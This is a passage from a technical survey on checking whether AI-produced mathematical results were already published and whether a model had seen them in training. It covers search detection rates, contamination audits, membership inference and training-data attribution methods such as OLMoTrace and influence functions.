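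### Testing the indexes on withdrawn papers

Papers withdrawn by their authors as duplicates make a natural test, because each is known to have an earlier source. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) used such papers to test AViD, a program meant to judge whether a paper's theorems are new. AViD translates a theorem into Lean, checks that it isn't trivial and looks for it in Mathlib. If it finds nothing there, it queries TheoremSearch and Matlas. A language model then labels each candidate as equivalent to the theorem, more general, more specific or different. AViD can also compare proofs by the lemmas they use, but the experiment didn't include that stage.

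Porto screened about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers for notes containing phrases such as "subsumed by", which left 33 candidates. AViD could read 26 of them. Porto studied five of these in detail, along with five ordinary papers matched by field and year. AViD produced Lean versions of the main statement for seven of the ten, four withdrawn and three ordinary.

The first results included false alarms. AViD judged a 2012 paper to be a duplicate of one from 2018, and three of the seven papers matched their own entries in the indexes. After Porto corrected both faults, AViD detected none of the four withdrawn papers as duplicates. In one case the search found an earlier paper, but for a result that the author had credited to it. The search missed Hardy and Littlewood's proof, from around 1928, of the result that led to the withdrawal.

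Four papers are too few to say much about the detection rate, the share of existing earlier solutions that a search finds. A search that found half of them would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Porto therefore also searched both indexes by name for the earlier works identified in 12 of the 26 withdrawal notes, and found none of them. Most of these works date from before 1991, and adding Matlas's older journals did not help. Porto concludes that the contents of the indexes set the limit, since better matching cannot find a paper that isn't in the index.

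This is very likely right for old journal articles, but the search by name is weaker evidence than Porto takes it to be. Both indexes match queries to the meaning of mathematical statements, and slogans don't normally contain authors' names, so a search by name could miss a work that is present. A few of the twelve works are on arXiv, the source of nearly all of TheoremSearch's material, so it is a little surprising that none of those appeared.

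The experiment also can't show how often AViD would mistake a new theorem for an old one. Porto read the Lean versions of the three ordinary papers and found that none faithfully expressed the original theorem. AViD reported an earlier source for one of the three, but it wasn't working from the full statement.

Porto also skipped Lean and measured how similar each paper's statements were to those in the indexes. Across 37 papers, the scores of the withdrawn papers did not differ significantly from those of the others. An earlier run had seemed to work, but most of its strong matches were papers matching themselves. Repeating these tests requires saved copies of the papers, because arXiv removes the source files when an author withdraws a paper.

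### What an empty search shows

After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began to report unsuccessful AI literature searches on the pages of the Erdős problems. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to have been published. Its value depends on the detection rate, d, and the chance before the search, p, that an earlier solution exists.

Imagine 100 AI solutions, 30 of which have an earlier solution somewhere. This makes p = 0.30, close to the share that Jiang and colleagues' tally of Tao's register gives. A search with d = 0.8 finds 24 of the 30 and misses six. It also comes back empty for the 70 solutions that really are new. So six of the 76 empty searches, about 8 per cent, conceal an earlier solution. With d = 0.5, it is 15 of 85, or about 18 per cent. In general, the chance that an earlier solution exists despite an empty search is

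p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

| Chance before the search (p) | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |

The values of p and d here are illustrative. The formula also assumes that the search never produces a false match, where an unrelated paper is taken for an earlier solution. If one new result in ten had a false match, the search would come back empty for only 63 of the 70 new results, and the 8 per cent would rise to 9.

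Neither p nor d is known well in practice. The register includes only the earlier solutions that somebody has found, so p may be above 0.30 for problems of that kind. It should be far lower for a famous conjecture with a long series of partial results. GPT-5's October search had a detection rate of at most two-thirds, so with p = 0.30, an empty result would leave at least a 12.5 per cent chance that an earlier solution exists. A search can't find solutions missing from its index. If TheoremSearch contained half of all earlier solutions and returned 45 per cent of those, d would be about 0.23, and an empty result would lower the chance only from 30 to 25 per cent.

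Repeating a search helps little, because the solutions it missed the first time tend to be ones it cannot find at all. Suppose 20 of the 30 earlier solutions are ordinary theorems in accessible papers, which the search finds 95 per cent of the time, and the other ten are passing remarks in papers that nobody has scanned. The first search finds 19, so 11 of the 81 problems with empty results do have an earlier solution. A second search of the same kind finds about one more and leaves ten of 80, which lowers the share from 14 per cent to just under 13. Lowering it much further requires a different kind of search, such as asking a specialist in a neighbouring field or restating the problem, as one would have to do for 1089.

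One could measure d by running a search on solved problems with their references hidden. The result would probably be too high, because people have already found those solutions, and the ones that matter here are those people have missed.

Small chances also add up across a list of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 open Erdős problems, on the premise that an open problem has no complete published solution for a model to reproduce. Most of the problems Bloom chose had received a great deal of attention, so the premise is very probably true of any one of them. But if each had an independent 1 per cent chance of having a forgotten solution, the chance of at least one such solution among the 68 would be about a half. One such problem would hardly change how the benchmark ranks the models, but anyone announcing a solution to one of the 68 as a discovery would still have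 to search the literature on that particular problem.

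## Contamination audits: testing whether the model had seen the answer

When a search turns up an earlier solution, the next step is to find out whether the model had seen it. Machine-learning researchers have long faced a similar problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions they use to measure models. A high score means little if the answers were in the training text, so researchers have devised audits to detect such contamination. They designed nearly all of these audits for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, and the audits are much less able to detect whether a model has seen a single forgotten theorem.

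### Matching passages in the training text

The most direct audit is to search the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search index for very large text collections, gives a typical procedure. A program cuts each benchmark question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, each starting one word after the previous string. It computes η, the share of these strings that appear in the collection. A question counts as clean if η is below 20 per cent, suspicious from 20 to just under 80 per cent, and dirty at 80 per cent or above. If a question gives 40 strings and the collection contains 34 of them, η is 85 per cent and the question is dirty.

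This procedure searches the training text for questions because an answer may be only a number or a letter. For an open problem, an auditor has to search for the text of the earlier proof instead. Erdős's questions are widely available on the web, so finding one in the training text doesn't show that the model had seen a proof.

Developers use similar searches to clean their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models whose developers looked for sequences of eight tokens (words or word fragments) that training documents shared with any of 208 benchmarks. They removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. At most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any part of the data matched, but this method can't find a question that someone has paraphrased or translated. It also raises false alarms. In *SRPO* (2026), an eight-token check flagged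 three passages in a mathematics benchmark, all of them stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such filters miss in the case of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. The researchers converted the texts to vectors, much as TheoremSearch does with theorems, and found the training texts closest to each benchmark question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76 per cent of the problems in another. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 per cent of these duplicates. Olmo 3's training data also still contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions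 in a benchmark of logic puzzles.

Auditors also need to judge whether a match would have helped solve the problem. *EULER* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for mathematical discovery, includes an audit with 146 overlap alerts, for example where a document shared a title or a named object with a test problem. Two curators who had not seen the system's results judged that 23 of the alerts pointed to material that would substantially shorten the work, such as a proof idea or a theorem with the answer. The other 123 involved only material on the same subject.

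### Membership inference

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training on a passage tends to raise the probabilities of that passage's tokens. In *membership inference*, an auditor who has access to a model but not to its training text tests whether the model gives a passage suspiciously high probabilities.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used score, Min-K% Prob, which considers only the least expected tokens. The idea is that an unfamiliar passage usually contains a few real surprises, while a familiar one contains fewer. If E is the number of tokens in the least probable k per cent, the score is

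Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over those E tokens only. Take a passage of ten tokens and let k be 20, so that E is 2. If the two lowest probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the score is (−2.30 − 3.00)/2 = −2.65. If they are 0.01 and 0.002, it is (−4.61 − 6.21)/2 = −5.41. An auditor who set the threshold at −4 would classify the first passage as seen and the second as unseen. But the first may simply be a cliché. "Let n be a positive integer" is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the paper it comes from.

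Researchers usually report the quality of such a score as its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of only 0.599 for Min-K% Prob on open models, even though they scored whole collections of text, which is easier than scoring single passages.

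More elaborate tests do better, but not by much. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models on random halves of text collections, so that for any passage they could compare models that had trained on it with models that had not. When models went through the text once, as is usual, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had a billion parameters. Repetition made detection easier. The AUC for one model rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it went through half as much text twice. A famous proof, which many documents repeat, should therefore be easier to detect than one that appears in a single old paper.

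Some earlier reports of success were flawed because researchers, to get texts the model had certainly not seen, used ones written after its training cutoff, which differ from older texts in subject and vocabulary. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrates the problem by using classifiers that separate "seen" from "unseen" texts without using the model, for instance by recognising which ones date from before 2023. An auditor who compared a scanned 1977 paper with papers from 2026 would face an extreme version of this problem, since the typesetting, notation and scanning errors would all differ.

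A text can also score high without having been in the training set. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item. This is a serious defect in a copyright case, which may depend on one specific document. It matters less here because the auditor mainly wants to know whether the 1977 argument reached the model, and training on a survey that repeats it would be enough.

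### Pooling many weak scores

Because single scores are noisy, a method called LLM Dataset Inference combines them across a thousand or more texts and compares the average with that of similar texts the model has not seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and two others on 25 open models. Only 201 of 335 tests, or 60 per cent, gave the right answer.

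Dataset Inference did well when the seen and unseen texts were random parts of one collection. But it wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had been trained on portions of two benchmarks that its developers had not used, probably because those portions differed from the controls in difficulty or style. Another method avoids the need for real controls by having a small language model write artificial ones. On benchmark-sized datasets, a classifier could usually tell the artificial texts from the real ones without using the audited model, and the method gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases.

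### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

If a model is less accurate on questions from after its training cutoff, contamination may have inflated its earlier scores. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2 per cent of questions correctly without searching. Excluding 65 questions that overlapped with its training period lowered its accuracy to 52.7 per cent. *MathArena* (2025) makes a similar comparison between the 2024 and 2025 versions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Many models did 10 to 20 per cent better on the 2024 version than their 2025 results would suggest.

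Models may score lower on newer questions simply because those questions are harder. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4 per cent better on competition problems from before its cutoff. Every model tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the pattern was mixed or reversed for some other competitions. In medicine, *LiveMedBench* (2026) found lower accuracy on recent cases for 32 of 38 models. Contamination or outdated medical knowledge could explain the difference.

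One remedy is to subtract the results of a control model, as in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). If s is a model's average score, the measure is

(s_model − s_control) before the cutoff − (s_model − s_control) after it.

Suppose the audited model falls from 70 to 60 and the control from 65 to 55. The gap between them stays at 5 points, so the measure is 5 − 5 = 0, which suggests that the questions became harder for both models. With other companies' models as controls, the researchers found no significant jump at the cutoff of any of four leading models, including GPT-5.5. But the result for GPT-5.5 depended on the choice of control. When the researchers compared it with archived forecasts that its own model family had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 or 0.108, depending on the analysis.

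An older model cannot have trained on anything published after its release, but it is an imperfect control. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a low score from such a model may mean only that it was too weak for the task.

It is also hard to interpret a result in which performance doesn't drop at the training cutoff. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) reports how well language models predicted which drug targets would enter clinical trials. Their AUC changed by only −0.007 at the cutoff, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.035 to +0.021. The researchers note that approximate cutoff dates could hide a real drop, as could trials announced before the cutoff but started after it. The same problem arises in mathematics, where a proof may circulate in talks and drafts long before it appears in a journal.

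Even a model's training cutoff may be a guess. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, lists a disclosed cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 but infers the cutoffs of two Claude models from their release dates. Anthropic also distinguishes the date a model's training data ends from the date up to which its knowledge is reliable, because a model may have seen recent material but recall it poorly.

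### Changing the problem

If a model has memorised a question, rewording it should lower the model's accuracy. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests this on models that researchers deliberately contaminated. They measured how much better each model did on the original questions than on paraphrases, then subtracted the same gap for a clean model, since a paraphrase can be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The remaining gap averaged 18.7 percentage points for models trained on the test questions and was about zero for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. The test detected between 62 and 86 per cent of the contaminated models, depending on the method of contamination, and flagged none of the clean ones. Without the subtraction, it would have wrongly indicated widespread contamination on one benchmark.

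A model trained on paraphrases of a question may also answer a new paraphrase correctly. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half of the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on the originals of those questions rose from 66 to about 86 per cent, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training, so an audit comparing the two halves would not have detected the contamination.

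An auditor can change a theorem's mathematics instead of its wording. In Guruswami and Gopalan's problem about cliques, for example, each check requires an even number of 1s, and an auditor could require a multiple of three instead. GPT-5's proof then fails, because its variables can only be 0 or 1, and arithmetic modulo 3 has a third value, 2. Squaring every variable repairs the proof, since the squares of 0, 1 and 2 leave remainders of 0, 1 and 1 when divided by 3. If nobody has published the repaired version, a model that finds it can do more than recite the proof, though it may still have started from a proof it remembered.

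### Asking the model to complete the source

A model that can continue a passage word for word has almost certainly seen it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test in which the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B received only the opening of each question in a 500-question mathematics benchmark. It completed far too many questions for guessing to explain, reproducing the rest of 54.6 per cent of them from the first 60 per cent of the text and 39.2 per cent from the first 40 per cent.

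OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more persistent audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns, adapting its prompts as it went, to elicit details from three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three models reproduced the official fix, or exact wording from the task, for some of the problems. GPT-5 could see the official fix and could have leaked part of it in a hint, so another model checked the worst cases for this. Google's model needed only a task's identification number to give details of the description and the fix. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

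An auditor could give a model the first half of an obscure lemma and ask for the second half, or describe the result and ask where it was published. The model must not have web access during the test, or it could look up the source, as GPT-5 Pro may have done with Alon's paper on cliques.

A model's failure to complete or cite a source is much weaker evidence about whether it has seen that source than success is. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted from a model and how well membership inference detected it. A model may therefore retain some trace of a text it cannot recite.

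### Answers found while the model works

An agent with web access can come across the answers during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. Search agents found about 3 per cent of the questions from three widely used benchmarks, along with their answers, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. After Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 per cent. Other websites may also have the answers.

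Investigators can look for this kind of contamination in the agent's log. *Agent2World* (2025) collected all the text that an agent had retrieved for each task and checked it for any ten-word sequence that also appeared in the reference solution. It found none in 50 tasks. Like other overlap tests, this would miss a page that gives the solution in different words.

The log also has to show how much each search result helped. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes between search results that reveal only a benchmark's name, pages that give context for the question, and pages that state the answer. An agent working on an Erdős problem could similarly open a forum page that only restates the problem, one that names a useful theorem, or one that contains the proof.

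### Exposure is not use

A positive audit shows that the answer, or something close to it, was available to the model, but the model may still have reached its answer another way. In the documentation for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved check on a benchmark of difficult web searches flagged 11 correct answers where the agents had come across unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the pages containing them and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. They did not need the leak for those eight, though they may have relied on it the first time. The other three are also ambiguous, since a second attempt can fail by chance.

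Repeating this experiment with training data would require training the model again without the document, which is far too expensive for a leading model. Spiesberger and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They further trained three small models on 10,000 examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of the examples with reworked test questions, which raised accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark by 10 to 11 percentage points. Exposure therefore improved results on average, but the experiment cannot show which individual answers depended on it.

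An arbitrary detail in the answer is better evidence that the model used an earlier source. To pass one SWE-bench task, a model had to name a new parameter `edit_only`, although the task description did not require that name. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning trace that this parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI points out that the model could not have learned this from the task. In a proof, the equivalent would be an unusual choice of notation, a constant larger than the argument needs, or a mistake copied from an earlier paper. Short proofs contain few such details, so a model could use an old proof without leaving any sign.

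### Why a negative result may mean little

An audit can come back negative because the model never saw the answer or because the audit was too weak to detect that it had. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a way to estimate an audit's strength beforehand. Let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones, and let m be the number of questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting contamination, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the audit needs the share of leaked questions to be at least about

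2.486 / (e√m).

For 400 questions and e = 0.5, this is 2.486/10, or about 25 per cent. If a tenth of the questions had leaked, the audit would probably miss it. Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula is unreliable when m is small.

With only one obscure paper (m = 1), there is nothing to average. Suppose a membership test has an AUC of 0.7, about the best that Hayes and colleagues achieved under ordinary conditions, and that its scores for seen and unseen papers follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it would detect only about 18 per cent of the papers that the model had seen. If an auditor began with even odds that the model had seen the paper, a negative result should lower the probability only to 46 per cent, while a positive result would raise it to about 79 per cent.

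Even these figures are valid only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can know it for a large model, because measuring it would require copies of the model trained without the text in question. A benchmark auditor can approximate the rate using similar questions the model has not seen. For a paper from 1977, the natural controls would be other papers from the same journal and decade, but an outsider cannot tell which of those were in the training text.

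| Audit | What it can do with one old paper |
|---|---|
| Overlap search | Find the proof's text, if the auditor can search the training data |
| Membership inference | Give a single noisy score |
| Cutoff comparison | Nothing, since the paper predates every model |
| Altered problem | Show that the model can go beyond the published proof |
| Completion prompt | Give strong evidence if it succeeds, and very little if it fails |

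An audit that searches only for the original paper may also miss contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that paraphrases, solution fragments and discussions that point to the answer can remain after developers delete the original questions. A model can likewise learn an old theorem from a review, a translation, lecture notes or a later paper that uses it. For Erdős problem 281, an audit that looked only for the original source of Rogers's theorem would find no contamination even if the model had learned the theorem from one of the later papers that mention it.

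People also misjudge how obscure a document is. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) checked a collection presumed unpublished against the public training data of OLMo 2. It classed a document as seen if the document's sentences had at least 100 matches in that data, and 21 per cent of the documents met that threshold.

### When the training data is secret

Developers of the leading models do not publish their training data, and outsiders usually can't see the token probabilities that most membership tests require. Lau and colleagues avoid the need for these probabilities by asking a model for the next token of a passage twice, once with only the passage so far and once after showing it similar texts from the same collection. The extra texts tend to help with unfamiliar material but disrupt recall of memorised material. On open models, this method separated seen from unseen collections with an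 AUC of 0.952.

The method did not work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied to the passage as a chatbot would instead of continuing it. For Kimi K2.6 and two versions of DeepSeek, texts that had probably been in the training data scored close to texts from 2026. A very capable model already predicts ordinary text well, so the extra texts change few of its predictions.

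The developer can check for contamination much better than any outsider because it can search its own training data for the old proof, first for exact wording and then for passages with a similar meaning. It could publish the result without releasing the data. Zarzecki and colleagues likewise conclude that openness about training data is more reliable than statistical tests. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's report, or persuade the developer to let an independent auditor run the search.

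Without the developer's help, an auditor can search public collections of web text, or use tools that locate matching documents in the training data of open models. If the proof appears there, a commercial developer with a larger collection probably had it too. If it does not, the developer may still have obtained it from licensed journals or scanned books. The auditor can also prompt any model to complete passages from the earlier paper. The results are more convincing if the auditor runs the same test on equally obscure papers published after the training cutoff, to see how often the model succeeds by guessing.

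Authors can make future audits easier by inserting random strings, called canaries, in their documents before publication, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Suppose an author draws one string at random from 100, publishes it in the document and keeps the other 99 private. If a model later assigns the published string the highest probability of the 100, this suggests that the model has seen the document. A model that had never seen it would rank the published string first 1 per cent of the time, so the author knows the false-alarm rate exactly. Canaries cannot be added to papers that are already in print.

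## Tracing an output back to its sources

Tracing starts from the AI system's output and searches for the documents behind it, so it could turn up a source nobody had suspected. A contamination audit instead starts from an earlier paper somebody has already found.

### Looking for shared text

Scanning trillions of words for every phrase in a proof would take far too long, so search tools sort the text beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the eight-word text "let n be even let n be odd", the sorted positions are 3, 7, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 8. The two occurrences of "let n be", at positions 1 and 5, are next to each other in the list. The occurrences of any phrase form one unbroken block, and a program can find each end of the block by repeatedly halving the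 part of the list it has to search. In a list of five trillion entries, finding each end takes a little over 40 halvings.

The infini-gram indexes cover five trillion tokens and take up seven bytes per token. Counting a phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used such an index to build a tracing tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool processes a response in five steps:

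1. From each token of the response, it finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the training data. One lookup per token is enough, because the best match is always next to the place where the response's own text would fall in the sorted list. The tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one, and no run may continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the response.
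3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and also merges extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

For the largest OLMo 2 model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took 4.46 seconds per response.

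A match may still be weak evidence of an output's source. In one example, OLMo solves a competition problem, and the tool finds one line of the solution in the training data, the calculation that there are 10!/(4!·6!) = 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Many solutions to other problems contain the same line, so the match hardly shows where this one came from. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response. A long run of distinctive wording would be much better evidence, but a model that rewrites what it has memorized won't produce a matching run.

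The invented example below shows how little rewriting this takes. Each column gives a proof that a finite graph contains a cycle if every point has at least two neighbours.

| Published proof | The same proof in other notation |
|---|---|
| Let G be a finite graph in which every vertex has at least two neighbours. | Suppose each node of a finite network H has two or more links. |
| Take a longest path v₁, v₂, …, vₖ. | Choose a route x₀, x₁, …, xₘ that visits as many nodes as possible without repeats. |
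| Every neighbour of v₁ lies on the path, since otherwise we could extend it. | No link from x₀ leads off the route, or a longer one would exist. |
| One of these neighbours is vⱼ with j ≥ 3, so v₁, …, vⱼ form a cycle. | Hence x₀ has a link to some xᵢ with i > 1, which closes a loop. |

A mathematician sees immediately that the two versions make the same argument, but the longest run of words they share is "a finite". Changing only the letters used as symbols would make text matching nearly as ineffective, because the match would break at every symbol and leave only stock phrases such as "take a longest path".

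*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in computer code, where the names programmers choose serve as notation. The researchers took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and tested how well several tools could find the originals. A tool scores 100 if it always ranks the true source first and 50 if it always ranks it second. On fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3. The researchers' own tool, which first finds code with a similar vector and then compares short sequences of characters, scored 89.6. That figure seems to include some fragments with no names replaced, but in a separate test, raising the chance of replacing a name from 10 to 60 per cent lowered the tool's average score by only 4 points.

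These fragments came directly from the collection, so the experiment measures how well each tool matches altered code to its source, not how often models alter the code they copy. It also excluded code that does the same job but is written differently, because such code may have no single identifiable source. The rewritten graph proof is closer to this harder case than to simple renaming.

### Influence functions

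Another approach is to estimate, without comparing texts, how the probability of an output would change if one training document had been given slightly more or less weight. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation, so influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the effect by a calculation on the trained model.

Let θ stand for all the model's adjustable numbers, and let L be its loss on a text, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives that text. The influence of a training document z on an output q is

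I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the document, a list that gives, for each number in θ, how fast the loss on z rises as that number increases.
- ∇L(q) is the same list for the output. The superscript T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, after applying H⁻¹ to the second, and adds up the results.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the numbers in θ change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

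If z receives a small extra weight ε in training, the best values of θ move by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z). This lowers the loss on z, and θ moves most in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. The output's log probability then rises by about ε·I(z, q), so a positive score means that more weight on the document would have made the output more likely.

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, the output's gradient is (2, 1), and H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A document with gradient (1, 0) has influence 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, while one with gradient (0, 1) has influence 1 × 1/0.5 = 2. The second document has four times the influence, even though the output depends less on the number it changes, because the rest of the training data only weakly constrains that number.

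For a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, H would have about 49 quintillion entries. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) approximates H with EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. The paper leaves out the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and estimates H from 100,000 documents. Other methods compress the gradients or leave out H entirely. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a large model before that point.

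### Facts and reasoning

Even with these shortcuts, ranking all the training data for one question would take about as much computation as training the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore ranked a sample of five million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

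| Answer among the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in sampled documents outside the 500 most influential. The influential documents more often showed how to do that kind of calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for finding a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents.

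Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply learned procedures rather than looking up answers. This is convincing for school arithmetic. If it extended to research, a proof recalled from one old paper might show up as strong influence from that paper, and a rediscovered proof as weaker influence from many papers that use the same technique. But nobody has shown this for research proofs, and the method would probably miss the old paper, because a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from OLMo 2's training data would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of including any particular document. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models might depend on rare documents missing from their sample, though they think this unlikely for such easy questions.

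### Checking influence against retraining

Training small models with and without certain documents directly tests influence scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same collection without the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland, and likewise for other facts. They also removed many sentences that mention only one of the two. For facts that only the first model had learned, they then checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

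Relevant sentences scored higher on average than others, but the scores were poor at identifying the source of a particular fact. In one collection, at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and in the other, at most 26 per cent did. For the model trained on Wikipedia, one leading method mostly picked sentences that mention only one half, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These figures also come from a favourable set-up, in which the method compared the right answer with a wrong one, whereas an investigator with a single proof has no such pair to compare.

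The retraining also showed how hard it is to attribute an output to any set of documents. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the facts they supported by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. A model can often guess a fact or infer it from related ones. Likewise, if a forgotten theorem appears in its original paper and in two surveys, deleting the original may change nothing. The original's influence would then be close to zero, even though the model learned the theorem from the literature.

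In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition by teaching a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. They then used each attribution method to look for the documents stating a given fact. As the number of these documents rose from 1 to 50, the share recovered fell from 70 to 45 per cent for EK-FAC and from about 90 to under 10 per cent for TRAK, a method that compresses gradients. TRAK recovered almost none of them when irrelevant documents worded like the test question were added.

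They traced much of the trouble to the loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual gradient equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so a token the model has learned thoroughly contributes almost nothing to the calculation. This is a serious fault in a tool for detecting recall, because a memorised proof would consist largely of such tokens.

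Switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document greatly improved the results on the invented facts. Yu and colleagues then used a benchmark of real facts. As *TRAK* (2023) explains, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts and keep only the facts that it gets right after fine-tuning but not before. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. With their changes, the drop grew from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. For TRAK, changing the loss function alone raised it from 8 to 40 per cent. The methods had therefore become much better at finding documents that the model needed, at least after fine-tuning on a small collection.

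Plain word matching with BM25 still worked well on the invented facts, largely because each fact had distinctive words. Influence scores would help an investigator most when an old proof and a new one share few words, but these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

A faster method, *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), learns small adjustments to the model's internal activity that imitate the effect of extra training on particular subsets of the data, instead of calculating gradients for the training documents. It measures how each adjustment changes the output's probability, then solves for a short list of documents that would explain these changes. Its accuracy score is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on different subsets, where 1 is perfect. On a model with 1.38 billion parameters, *STRIDE* scored 0.17, the best of the methods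 compared, and simple word matching scored 0.09. Chance differences between training runs probably lower the score that any method can reach, but 0.17 is still far too low to establish where a single proof came from.

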